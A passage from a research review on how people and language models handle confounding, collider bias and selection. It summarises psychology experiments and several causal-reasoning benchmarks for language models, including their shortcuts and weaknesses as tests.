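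The irradiation diagram is a less clear success. If irradiation affects the gut only by altering the fruit, it should make no further difference among cases with altered fruit. In the list, however, gut damage occurred in 80% of those cases with irradiation and only 10% of those without. This suggests that irradiation also harms the gut by another route. It would then be a confounder, and the fruit would have no effect. Waldmann and Hagmayer say that the third variable must be held fixed if the data contradict the chain in this way. As with the fruit investigators, the students used a causal story to decide which cases to compare, but apparently did not check whether the data fit it.

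### Numbers that never reach the screen

The economist Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied selection with a simple estimation task. Enke had in mind news sources that pass on whatever agrees with their audience's beliefs. Each round went as follows:

1. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. The participant's job was to estimate their average.
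2. The participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100.
3. The computer showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three, it added others at random to make three.
4. The participant estimated the average, and earned more for a more accurate answer.

Nobody could start without correctly answering questions about these rules. In one round, participants saw 150, normally guessed "above", and then saw 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers must both be below 100, so the best guess for each is 70, the average of 50, 70 and 90. The best estimate is therefore

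(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

A control group got the same information, but the computer showed them a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number. Their average answer in this round was 109.8, compared with 119.4 for the people who had to infer the missing numbers.

Enke scored each answer from 0 (the best estimate) to 1 (the plain average of the visible numbers). The scores clustered at the two ends, so the mean of about 0.5 does not show that people typically corrected for half of the problem. Of the 224 participants across three versions of the task, 150 were not close to the best estimates. Of those 150, 51 typically just averaged the visible numbers, and many of the others were inconsistent from round to round. Among participants whose answers followed a stable rule, 87% either corrected fully or did not correct at all.

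The arithmetic was not the main obstacle. When Enke asked people what ten numbers would average if all of them were above 100, or all below, almost 80% answered correctly. Enke then varied the task to find out what was going wrong:

| Change | Effect on neglect of the missing numbers |
|---|---|
| A reminder to pay attention to the numbers not shown | mean fell from 0.5 to 0.3, median from 0.5 to 0.1 |
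| Feedback on six earlier rounds | no improvement |
| Numbers hidden at random | about the same as with selection |
| Easier or fewer visible numbers | lower by 0.2 to 0.3 |

When numbers were hidden at random, participants didn't have to understand selection. They only had to remember that each hidden number was worth 100 on average, yet many still averaged only the visible ones. Enke also compared rounds in which any missing number had to be 70, so the correction was equally simple in all of them. People who had to average awkward numbers such as 104 and 148 still neglected the missing ones more than people who saw only 130s.

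Enke concludes that many participants never thought of the missing numbers, and that working on the visible numbers made this more likely. The reminder helped without explaining how to make the correction, which fits that explanation. But some participants still failed to account for the missing numbers with the reminder on the screen, so some probably thought of them and didn't know how to correct for them. People were also confident in their answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, they rarely changed an estimate after seeing that others with the same information had reached a different one.

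### Selection that people have to discover

Outside the laboratory, people seldom know the selection rule. In *Endogenous sample selection*, Esponda and Vespa (2018) left 134 participants to work it out over 100 rounds. In each round, the participant and two computers voted for either a risky project or a safe one, and the project with the most votes went ahead. The risky project paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad, while the safe one paid a known amount in between. Participants found out whether the risky project was good only if it went ahead. Nobody told them that a quarter of the risky projects were good, or how accurate the computers were.

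For 66 of the participants, the computers had some expertise. They always voted for a good risky project, and each voted for a bad one a third of the time. The graph is

Quality → Computers' votes → Project goes ahead ← Participant's vote.

Going ahead is a collider, and the rates in the experiment imply these results:

| | Participant voted for the project | Participant voted against it |
|---|---|---|
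| Good projects that go ahead | 100% | 100% |
| Bad projects that go ahead | 56% | 11% |
| Share of good ones among those that go ahead | 38% | 75% |

The true share of good projects is 25% regardless of how the participant votes. Among projects that went ahead, the share looks much higher, and it looks highest when the participant voted against them.

Participants could have solved the problem simply by looking back at the rounds their own vote had decided. A participant's vote matters only when the computers disagree, and these computers disagreed only about bad projects, so the risky project had been bad in every one of those rounds. Anyone who noticed this would have stopped voting for it. Participants could see the full history after every round, but only three of the 66 correctly explained the best strategy.

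The rest mostly believed what they had seen. On average, 56% of the projects they had observed were good, and they estimated that 48% of all projects were good. The true share in the rounds they played was 26%. They also estimated that 45% of projects were good in the rounds where their own vote had been decisive, but none were. The other 68 participants played with computers that voted at random, so the projects they saw were representative. They estimated the share at 31%, close to the true 25%.

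Participants did a little better than completely naive people would. Esponda and Vespa measured how high the safe payment had to be before people stopped choosing the risky project. Someone who took the visible record at face value and didn't mind risk would switch at 3, and someone who understood the selection would switch at 1. Those who had settled on a strategy switched at 2.29 on average. They tended to react more strongly to rounds in which their own vote had been decisive, and in a fitted model the median participant gave these rounds four to five times as much weight as others. This offset part of the bias, even though they didn't understand it.

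Participants had only a weak incentive to work out the best strategy, because the naive one earned about 94% as much for someone indifferent to risk. But the group without selection faced similarly small incentives and did fairly well. Esponda and Vespa also point to earlier experiments in which people knew the underlying probabilities. In some of these, nearly half the participants learned to reason correctly. The problem seems to be much harder when people have to discover the selection from its results.

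### Why selection seems harder to notice

People can sort data by a confounder that has been measured, but they can't see the cases that selection has removed. Enke's control group provides the best evidence that this absence matters, because showing a stand-in for each missing number removed nearly all of the error without adding any information.

Visibility can't be the whole explanation, though. Waldmann and Hagmayer's students overlooked a confounder that was printed on every card, and Esponda and Vespa's participants could have found the answer in the rounds they had already seen. In both experiments, people had the necessary data but didn't know which cases to compare. The tasks also differed too much for their error rates to show that selection is generally harder to correct for than confounding. A fair test would use one task and vary only whether the bias came from confounding or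 selection.

Participants in the selection experiments also had an easier task than many researchers do. They had to estimate an average or a success rate, so they only needed to realise that the visible cases were unusually good or high. In the lamp factory, someone would have to work out how the missing lamps make two unrelated defects look correlated. People who miss the simpler problem would probably miss this one too, but the experiments did not test it.

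People may also condition on a collider because controlling for more variables sounds safer. Beginners showed little sign of this in Waldmann and Hagmayer's third experiment, where most did not control for the effects of the fruit or of the gut damage. The clearest example earlier in this report is an expert, Rubin, who insisted on adjusting for every observed covariate that precedes the treatment. Statistical training may create the habit by warning students about omitted variables more often than about harmful controls. This is a guess, because the experiments here did not compare people with different training or different ways of describing a control variable.

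### Trained researchers

Published papers are indirect evidence of how well researchers handle these problems. As noted earlier, the Table 2 fallacy is common, and many papers don't discuss unmeasured confounding. But a paper may leave something out because of convention or lack of space, so these faults don't show what its authors understood.

The economist List (2026) argues that experimenters take care to assign treatments at random but tolerate non-random entry into the sample, which occurs in most published experiments. List shows that the biases from non-random assignment and non-random entry have the same mathematical form. Suppose a training course would raise weekly pay by 10 dollars for half of all workers and do nothing for the rest. If 60% of those who would benefit volunteer for a trial, compared with 20% of the others, then three-quarters of the volunteers benefit. The trial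 finds an average gain of 7.50 dollars, while the average for all workers is 5 dollars.

The estimate of 7.50 dollars is correct for the volunteers and is wrong only when applied to all workers. List calculates that this bias can be large in a typical experiment. He recommends natural field experiments, which take place in ordinary settings without participants knowing they are in a study. Where that is impossible, he proposes changes in how researchers report their results. List is describing common practice and does not test whether researchers notice the problem. Some may be well aware of it but unable to study people who decline to take part.

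### Hints, feedback and teaching

The aids that worked in these experiments directed people's attention to what they needed to consider. Waldmann and Hagmayer's hint named the variable that mattered, and Enke's reminder mentioned the missing numbers, though the hint helped only when the cards were already sorted. Feedback on results did not help, perhaps because a single result is weak evidence about the method behind the estimate. In six of Enke's eight main rounds, even the best possible estimate differed from the true average, so participants who learned that an answer was wrong could easily blame bad luck.

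Teaching a general principle is harder, because learners then have to recognise the problem themselves. Burns and Wieth's training on the collider principle helped people with the Monty Hall problem, which is encouraging, but that puzzle has a fixed structure and few variables. Waldmann and Hagmayer's results with diagrams suggest that beginners can use a causal graph to decide what to compare, but may keep trusting it when the data contradict it. Lessons on causal graphs would therefore need to teach people to check a graph against the data as well as read it. Enke's reminder worked, but it was on the screen whenever participants made an estimate, so we don't know whether they would have looked for missing numbers in a new problem without it.

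## How do language models reason when told what causes what?

Researchers can describe a causal graph to a language model in words, as psychologists do with students, and check whether its answers fit the graph. Models from 2023 did badly on such tests, and recent ones do much better. But a model can score well on some of the questions without any causal reasoning, and on others a defensible answer may be marked wrong.

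### CLadder

In 2023 Zhijing Jin and other researchers released CLadder, a large set of causal questions, and the program that generated them. Each question describes a small causal graph, usually gives some probabilities or a correlation, and has a yes-or-no answer that the program calculates from its own formulas. As *CRAwDAD* (2025) explains, some questions contradict common sense and others use made-up variables, so general knowledge is little help.

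Two of the ten question types concern colliders. For the earlier hospital example, an explaining-away question might be whether a patient with a broken leg is less likely to have pneumonia. A collider-bias question would give the correlation between the two conditions among patients and ask whether this means one affects the other.

According to *CRAwDAD*, GPT-4 originally answered 70.4% of the questions correctly when told to reason step by step. Guessing would score about 50%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the program to write 9,866 new questions and tested old and recent models.

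| | All questions | Explaining away | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 73% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning first | 92% | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 97% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 97% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first | 94% | 98% | 70% |
| Random forest | 87% | 92% | 100% |

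The random forest in the last row is a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. It used only surface features of each question, such as its length, its first two probabilities and whether it contained words like "not" or "increase". After training on other questions from the same program, it answered every collider-bias question correctly.

It could do this because the program sets the answers to these questions without using the graph or the correlation. The answer is always no if the question is whether X affects Y, and always yes if the question is whether X does not affect Y.

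The wording may also explain why some capable models did badly. A careful reader could answer "no" to both versions of the question, because a correlation among patients does not "mean" either that pneumonia affects broken legs or that it has no effect on them. That reader would score 50% if the versions were equally common, and three of the models that Clarke and colleagues tested scored exactly 50.0%. Scores on these questions, whether low or perfect, are therefore poor evidence of whether a model understands colliders or is misled by collider bias.

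Clarke and colleagues found shortcuts in other question types too. When the question is whether an intervention would raise the chance of an outcome, comparing the first two probabilities in the text nearly always gives the right answer. They also trained four smaller models on CLadder questions. Before this training, the models scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. Copies of CLadder are widespread on the internet, so many recent models have probably seen some of it in training.

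In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of the graph and the background conditions, which left the questions with no definite answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities instead, the models still scored 11 to 21 percentage points above chance.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are most likely exploiting patterns learned from CLadder data. Their results show that a high CLadder score doesn't establish that a model reasons causally, but they are weaker evidence that the models don't reason. Someone without the description of the graph might sensibly compare the remaining probabilities, and would usually be right. Reasoning before answering also raised GPT-5.2's score by 15 points, which suggests that calculation helps in addition to recognising familiar patterns.

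Their last piece of evidence is CounterBench, a similar set of questions on which every commercial model scored between 48% and 53%, while the random forest scored 79%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.5 with reasoning are 39 points apart on CLadder and less than 2 points apart on CounterBench. When such different models all score near chance, the questions or the instructions may be part of the cause.

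### Corr2Cause

The other early test, Corr2Cause, works in the opposite direction. The model is told which variables are correlated and which are independent, and has to decide whether a causal claim follows (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*).

Suppose A, B and C are the only variables, A and B are each correlated with C, and A and B are independent of each other. Then C must be a collider, so A directly causes C. Now suppose instead that A and B are correlated but become independent once we condition on C. The graph could be a fork or a chain in either direction, so we can't conclude that A directly causes C.

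Jin and colleagues generated every distinct graph with two to six variables. They counted a claim as valid only if it held in every graph that fitted the stated correlations. In the test set, 15% of the claims were valid, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. The researchers therefore scored models by F1, which would give that program a zero. F1 combines the share of accepted claims that are valid with the share of valid claims that the model accepts.

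None of the 17 models did well. Random guessing gave an F1 of 20, GPT-4 scored 29, and the best model scored 33. GPT-4 accepted 48% of the valid claims, but only 21% of the claims it accepted were valid.

Extra training on the task raised the best F1 score to 95. It fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims, and to 68 when they kept the wording but replaced the letters A, B, C with Z, Y, X. Neither change affects the logic, so the model must have relied heavily on features of the text.

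Later models, trained to reason at length before answering, did better without any extra training on the task. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, reported an F1 of 66 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 65 for DeepSeek-R1. Their instructions outlined a standard procedure for the problem, so some of the improvement over GPT-4 may come from the instructions. The procedure has four steps:

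1. Find which pairs of variables have an arrow between them.
2. Find the colliders.
3. Work out the direction of as many of the remaining arrows as possible.
4. Check whether the claim holds in every graph that is still possible.

When the researchers gave each step its own prompt, the scores rose to 84 and 80. Both models found the colliders almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.99, and made most of their errors in the last two steps. Both models date from early 2025, so current models can probably do better.

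### The psychologists' task

CLadder and Corr2Cause have no human results for comparison, and most people would need some training in statistics to attempt them. In 2026 Dettki and colleagues instead gave more than 20 language models the task about societies, economies and the weather that Rehder and Waldmann had used with students. Each model made the same 11 judgements as the 48 students. These cover four situations, in all of which two causes share one effect:

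- predicting the effect from the causes (three judgements)
- judging one cause when the effect is unknown (two)
- judging one cause when the effect is present (three)
- judging one cause when the effect is absent (three)

The researchers tested eight conditions, varying whether the variables had their original names or random ten-character strings, whether the prompt contained irrelevant sentences, and whether the model reasoned step by step before giving a number. The students had seen only the original names without the irrelevant text, so only that version allows a direct comparison with people.

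For two causes C₁ and C₂ of an effect E, the study measured explaining away as

P(C₁ | E, not C₂) − P(C₁ | E, C₂)

and the Markov violation as the size of the difference

P(C₁ | C₂) − P(C₁ | not C₂).

Explaining away was about 0.1 for the students and well above that for most models. The Markov violation, which should be zero, was close to zero for most models. A minority of models made the same mistake as the students and treated the causes as related.

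Irrelevant text reduced explaining away in many models and made Markov violations more common, though still less common than in people. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away. Some models were much more consistent than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions, whereas the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent unless it reasoned step by step.

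### How much explaining away is right?

The models' larger figures are not necessarily better. The task gives no probabilities, so the right amount of explaining away depends on what someone assumes about the causes, as it did for the students.

To estimate these assumptions, Dettki and colleagues fitted a formula to each model's answers and to the students':

P(E) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂.

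C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each cause produces the effect by itself, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces it. The researchers then subtracted b from the average of m₁ and m₂. A result of 1 means the stated causes always produce the effect and nothing else ever does.

Most models scored higher than the students on this measure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1. The students' answers allowed more for unmentioned causes and for stated causes that sometimes fail to produce their effect. A few models scored lower than the students when answering immediately, but matched or slightly exceeded the students' score after reasoning step by step.

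The invented assumptions below, which include the two sets used earlier for the students' task, show how much this matters:

| Strength of each cause (m) | Chance of the effect without either (b) | How common each cause is | m − b | Correct explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 1.0 | 0.10 |

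A reasoner who takes the description literally should explain away strongly, while one who expects many causes it doesn't mention should explain away only a little. Both can be correct given their own assumptions. In the last row, the causes are so common that finding one is only weak evidence about the other, so even a literal reader's figure should be only 0.1.

As noted earlier, though, people explain away less than even their own assumptions imply, and the slider may be part of the reason. The students' average ratings on the slider covered a range of 66 points, compared with 95 for GPT-4o, which typed a number.

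The Markov violation is a better basis for comparison because its correct value is zero in every row of the table. On that measure, most models did better than the students. A different value is defensible only if we assume an unstated link between the two causes, and the prompt gave no instruction on whether to consider such links. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that people and models may therefore have understood the task differently.

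Taking the description literally could be a weakness outside the laboratory. If a society has high mobility and normal interest in religion, the assumptions in the first row make high urbanisation certain, while those in the third row give it a probability of only 62%. Real societies have many causes of mobility, so 62% is probably the more sensible answer.

### Why an earlier study found less

A year earlier, Dettki and colleagues had given the same task to four models and concluded that none of them fully captured explaining away. The two studies measured it differently. When the effect is present, the rating for one cause should be lowest if the other cause is present, higher if nobody knows whether it is, and highest if it is absent. The 2025 study checked both of these steps:

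| | From "present" to "unknown" | From "unknown" to "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | clear rise | rise of less than 2 points |
| GPT-4o | small rise | large rise |
| Claude 3 Opus | fall | large rise |
| GPT-3.5 | fall | rise of less than 2 points |

The 2026 measure is the sum of the two steps, so a large second step can hide a faulty first one. Suppose a model's ratings are 60 with the other cause present, 50 with it unknown and 90 with it absent. These ratings are inconsistent, yet the 2026 measure gives 0.3, which looks like strong explaining away. When we don't know whether the other cause is present, the probability is a weighted average of the probabilities for the two possibilities, so it must lie between 60 and 90. This holds whatever base rates or causal strengths we assume, so the fall in Claude 3 Opus's ratings is a real error.

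High scores in the 2026 study therefore do not prove that the newer models are free of this fault. They may be, since many are more capable and the 2025 study did not let models reason step by step. The 2026 study also provides some indirect evidence that several models are free of it. Dettki and colleagues fitted the formula to ten of a model's judgements and used it to predict the eleventh. For several models, the predictions were at least as accurate as those for the students, and contradictory ratings would have made the predictions less accurate.

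The studies give consistent results on Markov violations. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all treated the causes as unrelated, while GPT-3.5 made larger errors than the students. The researchers also fitted the mutation sampler, which assumes that people imagine a few states of the system, starting from an obvious one. It fitted the students' answers best with about four samples per judgement. The three better models needed between 26 and 44, enough for the starting state to have little influence, and the sampler described their answers no better than the ordinary causal model did. The shortcut that seems to explain people's errors therefore probably doesn't explain the remaining errors of these three models.

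### Passing by answering "no"

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that can interpret images, ten of them designed for self-driving cars. Its 7,285 questions are about real street scenes, and one type deals with collider bias. For example, the speeds of two cars that meet at a junction can seem related even if neither driver is reacting to the other. The collider is the meeting at the junction, and the speeds seem related because an observer sees only the pairs of cars that met there.

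The models that did best overall were among the worst on these questions:

| | All questions | Collider questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 71% | 29% |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 69% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 34% |
| WiseAD | 39% | 70% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 37% | 66% |
| SimLingo | 34% | 72% |

Across all 13 models, the two scores had a correlation of −0.62. The correct answer to the collider questions was often "no", so a model that usually answers "no" would do well on them whatever the picture showed. Chembu and colleagues therefore do not think the weaker models understand colliders better.

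If "no" is correct for 80% of the collider questions, a model that ignores the scene and answers "no" 90% of the time will score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. One that also ignores the scene but answers "no" 30% of the time will score 38%. If "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, both would score 50%.

A habit of this kind could plausibly explain the high scores. The low scores are harder to interpret, because a model could score 27% either by leaning towards "yes" or by mistakenly inferring that the cars' speeds are connected. A better test would ask the same question about pairs of scenes with different answers, for example by adding a scene in which the second driver is braking because of the first. A fixed preference for one word could not then produce a high score. Asking each question in a positive and a negative form is less effective, since the random forest exploited that in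 CLadder.

The same problem affects any test made up mostly of false causal claims. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) deals with it by scoring valid and invalid claims separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones, while GPT-4 Turbo judged every claim correctly. At the same rates, Haiku would have scored about 90% on a test with nine invalid claims for every valid one.

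### What the description supplies

The best evidence that language models can reason about colliders comes from tasks where habits and surface patterns are least likely to help. Most recent models treat two causes as independent even when the variables' names are meaningless strings, and o3-mini used statements about independence to find nearly all the colliders in Corr2Cause. These results are hard to explain if such models only repeat familiar causal facts.

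All of these text-based tasks, though, supply either the graph or a complete list of the correlations and independences. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder therefore doesn't test whether a model can judge if the evidence supports a causal conclusion at all, which real decisions often require. In the earlier vitamin example, a model given the graph could work out that it should not adjust for doctor visits, but a model given only the data might not be able to tell.

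In the earlier experiments, people mostly chose the right comparison when they had a diagram, but they rarely inferred from the results of selection that it had occurred. A model that reasons well about a collider it has been told about might also struggle to find one itself.

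## Do language models avoid these errors when they analyse data or run experiments?

Data rarely come with a causal graph, so researchers have given language models raw datasets, or simulated systems to experiment on, and asked them to work out some or all of the causal structure. Models from 2024 and early 2025 made most of the classic errors. Current models rarely choose the wrong variables to adjust for when a description gives them the graph, but many still offer an estimate when the data can't support one. Even the best models fail about half the time when they have to decide for themselves what to test.

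### Models from 2024 and early 2025

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on CausalPitfalls, a collection of 75 simulated datasets and 75 questions. Some datasets contain Simpson's paradox, such as one in which age confounds a drug's effect on recovery, and others contain Berkson's bias.

The models either read the raw data in the prompt or wrote code to analyse it. Another model, GPT-4o, marked their answers against a list of points. Three doctoral students in statistics also marked 150 of the answers, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum mark.

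OpenAI's o4-mini did best on Simpson's paradox and Berkson's bias together, scoring 41% when it read the data directly and 62% with code. Using code raised GPT-4.1's score from 17% to 47%, but lowered that of the small model Mistral-7B from 17% to 5%, because its code often failed to run. Each dataset has more than 500 rows, and both problems require comparing rates within groups, so a model that reads the rows directly can fail just by miscounting. For models that can write working code, the scores with code are therefore the better measure of causal reasoning.

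Each question came in five versions, each with fewer hints than the last. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all 15 kinds of problem, many of which have nothing to do with confounders or colliders, o4-mini's score fell from 61% on the easiest version to 18% on the hardest. With code, it fell from 57% to 33%. The hardest version also doesn't ask for adjusted rates or confidence intervals, so the models may have lost some points for omitting them. But it is the closest to ordinary use, since people who want help with an analysis often don't know what the confounders are.

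In a separate test, Du and colleagues simulated data on a drink and the health of the people who drink it, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders. They called the drink either HealthPlus or UltraSugar without changing the data:

| Name of the drink | True effect | GPT-4o's verdict | Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdict | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
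| UltraSugar | beneficial | harmful | harmful | beneficial |
| HealthPlus | harmful | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
| UltraSugar | harmful | harmful | harmful | beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini judged the drink by its name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time, so it did not follow the name and doesn't seem to have followed the data either. Each model was right in two of its four cases. The name should not have settled the question when the data pointed the other way, though it is reasonable to give a name some weight, since a drink called UltraSugar probably is unhealthy, and people also rely on what they find plausible. The test illustrates the problem, but four cases per model are too few to show how common it is.

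The models also gave causal explanations for a difference that may have been due to chance. Du and colleagues asked them whether real figures on Dutch research grants showed bias against women. Every model tested either attributed the raw difference in success rates to bias or brought up Simpson's paradox, the pattern in the Berkeley admissions. Neither explanation fitted the data, because women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields and there was no statistical evidence of bias within any field.

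In *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (2024), Huntington-Klein and Murray gave models no data and asked them to pick out the confounders in the Coronary Drug Project, a heart-disease trial for which experts had already published lists. The models were only slightly more likely to label a variable a confounder when the experts had, and their answers changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

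### When the data can't support an estimate

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested twelve mostly newer models in *CausalDS*. They generated random causal graphs, simulated data from them, and used a language model to turn each graph into a story about a realistic situation, with the arrows described in ordinary language. The twelve models reconstructed the graph perfectly from the story in 606 of 612 attempts, so in effect they had the graph.

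One type of question asks which variables must not be conditioned on when estimating an effect by adjustment. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy that encourages them to irrigate. Nobody has measured how permeable their soil is, which affects both whether they irrigate and how much soil they lose:

Subsidy → Irrigation → Erosion

Irrigation ← Permeability → Erosion.

A model can answer with a list of variables to adjust for. It can also answer that no adjustment will work but another method will, or that no method can give the average effect of irrigation.

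No measured variable blocks the back-door path through permeability, so adjustment won't work. The subsidy is an instrumental variable, like the doctor's enthusiasm in the earlier example about a useless drug. There, the instrument gave the right answer because the drug had the same effect on everyone, namely none. But suppose that half the farms have permeable soil, that the subsidy makes all of these farms irrigate, and that the others never do. Suppose also that irrigation adds 2 tonnes of erosion per hectare on permeable soil and would add 6 tonnes elsewhere, which is an average of 4. The subsidy then raises the share of farms that irrigate by 0.5 and average erosion by 1 tonne, so the instrument gives an estimate of

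1 / 0.5 = 2.

This is correct for the farms that respond to the subsidy. But the data contain no irrigated farms with impermeable soil, so they can't show what irrigation would do on such soil. No method can give the average effect without further assumptions.

Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered this question correctly in all three runs. Seven of the others answered in all three runs that another method would work. One of these, Kimi K2.6, noted in its reasoning that the instrument might not give the average effect, but then guessed that the question came from a course and had a simpler intended answer. Another, Claude Opus 4.8, assumed that the effects were linear, although this wasn't stated in the story.

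Leban and colleagues gave language models two exams, a realistic one with 100 tasks and a harder one with 200, and ran each model three times on both. The models gave 1,224 answers to questions about whether and how an effect could be estimated. Their most common reasoning error was concluding that an effect could be estimated when it couldn't, which they did 146 times. They made the opposite error 21 times and chose the wrong variables to adjust for only 14 times. Leaving out a measured confounder or adjusting for a harmful collider would normally count as choosing the wrong variables, so current models seem to avoid both errors when a story describes the causal graph.

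On the realistic exam, GPT-6 Astra got 96% of the questions with yes-or-no or similar answers right, while the others scored between 59% and 81%. Most of this difference came from questions on which the model should have declined to answer. When an answer did exist, eight of the twelve models were right at least 96% of the time. The harder exam has more cases in which no estimate is justified. For each type of question, this table shows how often some of the models were right to decline or not:

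| | Can the effect be estimated? | How large is the effect? | Which variables must not be adjusted for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83% | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 79% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 75% | 86% | 67% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74% | 66% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 36% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 37% | 35% | 28% |

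The percentages cover every case in which a model should have declined, along with any in which it declined but shouldn't have.

When asked whether an effect could be estimated, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised when it couldn't. When asked for the size of the effect, they made the right decision less than half the time. On the realistic exam, Opus 4.8 gave a figure in eight of the nine cases where it should have declined. It seems to have known how to check whether an estimate was justified, but often didn't check, or didn't act on the result, unless asked about it directly.

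When there is a hidden common cause, CausalDS gives credit only for declining to answer. This is stricter than good practice, because a careful researcher might instead give a range of possible effects, or an estimate with a sensitivity analysis such as an E-value. CausalPitfalls and the two benchmarks described below have no tasks on sensitivity analysis, so their scores don't show whether models would do one without being asked.

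Tests based on published research have a different weakness, because researchers seldom publish a study concluding that an effect can't be estimated. Leban and colleagues found that the effect could be estimated for 99.6% of the questions in their real-world sources. CauSciBench, which Acharya and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses published studies, textbook examples and synthetic data, and scores both the choice of method and the resulting estimate. It tests whether a model can analyse realistic data, but real studies like these offer few chances to test whether the model declines to give an estimate when the data can't support one. Nobody knows the true effect in most real studies, either, so a model that reproduces a published estimate may also reproduce its bias.

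### Repairing a system by experiment

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a simulated system that had started to perform badly and 15 experiments to find a fix. In one greenhouse, yields have fallen because the irrigation runs about 12 times a day, when the best rate is about 26. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with yield, but only because all three depend on a hidden difference between groups of plants.

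Each system has about 25 controls and 26 measurements. In each experiment, a model can either record 400 units as they are running or set any of the controls on a new batch of 400. It can also run code on the results. The names are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help. A repair succeeds if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement the best repair would.

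There are nine kinds of system, each designed to mislead a model that relies on correlations. Success rates for seven of them were:

| What makes the system difficult | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding makes a variable look like a cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Confounding reverses the sign of a correlation | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Selection has filtered the existing records | 58% | 56% | 50% |
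| A control works best at a middle dose | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two separate causes both need repair | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The figures for Opus 5.5 come from 60 systems of each kind. The figures for the other two models are rough because they come from only six systems of each kind, with three attempts at each system.

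All three models did far better with confounded or filtered data than with two separate causes. Their results with filtered data don't show that they detected the selection, because the filter affects only the existing records and a model can avoid it by experimenting on new batches. Reversed correlations were harder for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, probably because the existing data suggested moving a control the wrong way.

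Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple program to do the same task. It measures one batch, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions and then searches for the best dose. The program repaired 51% of the 54 systems that every model attempted, while GPT-6 Astra, the best model, averaged 53%. On the full set of 540 systems, the program repaired 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Opus 5.5.

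The program starts from correlations that may be spurious, but it uses them only to decide what to test. If a correlation is due to confounding, the program wastes an experiment but doesn't recommend a useless repair. Testing in both directions also protects it against reversed correlations. A model can therefore repair about half of these systems with very little causal reasoning, as long as it tests its guesses properly. But the program failed on every system with two separate causes or with a treatment that harmed a subgroup, and the models also failed on these two kinds.

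### Seeing only the survivors

In ACED, a model can largely avoid selection bias by running an experiment. This is harder in *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where experiments also return filtered data. *CausalGame* asked 30 models to design a drone by setting the strength of seven parts. Bad weather and enemy attacks destroy some of the drones, and the models see damage only on those that survive.

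In one group of scenarios, a working antenna sends out signals that help the enemy find the drone. Suppose bad weather breaks the antennas on 100 drones and leaves the antennas on another 100 intact, and 80 of the drones with broken antennas survive but only 50 of the others. Of the 130 survivors, 62% have broken antennas. Strengthening the antennas would mean losing more drones, even though the damage to the survivors makes the antenna look like a weak point. Judging from the survivors alone is similar to the mistake Enke's participants made when they averaged only the numbers on the screen.

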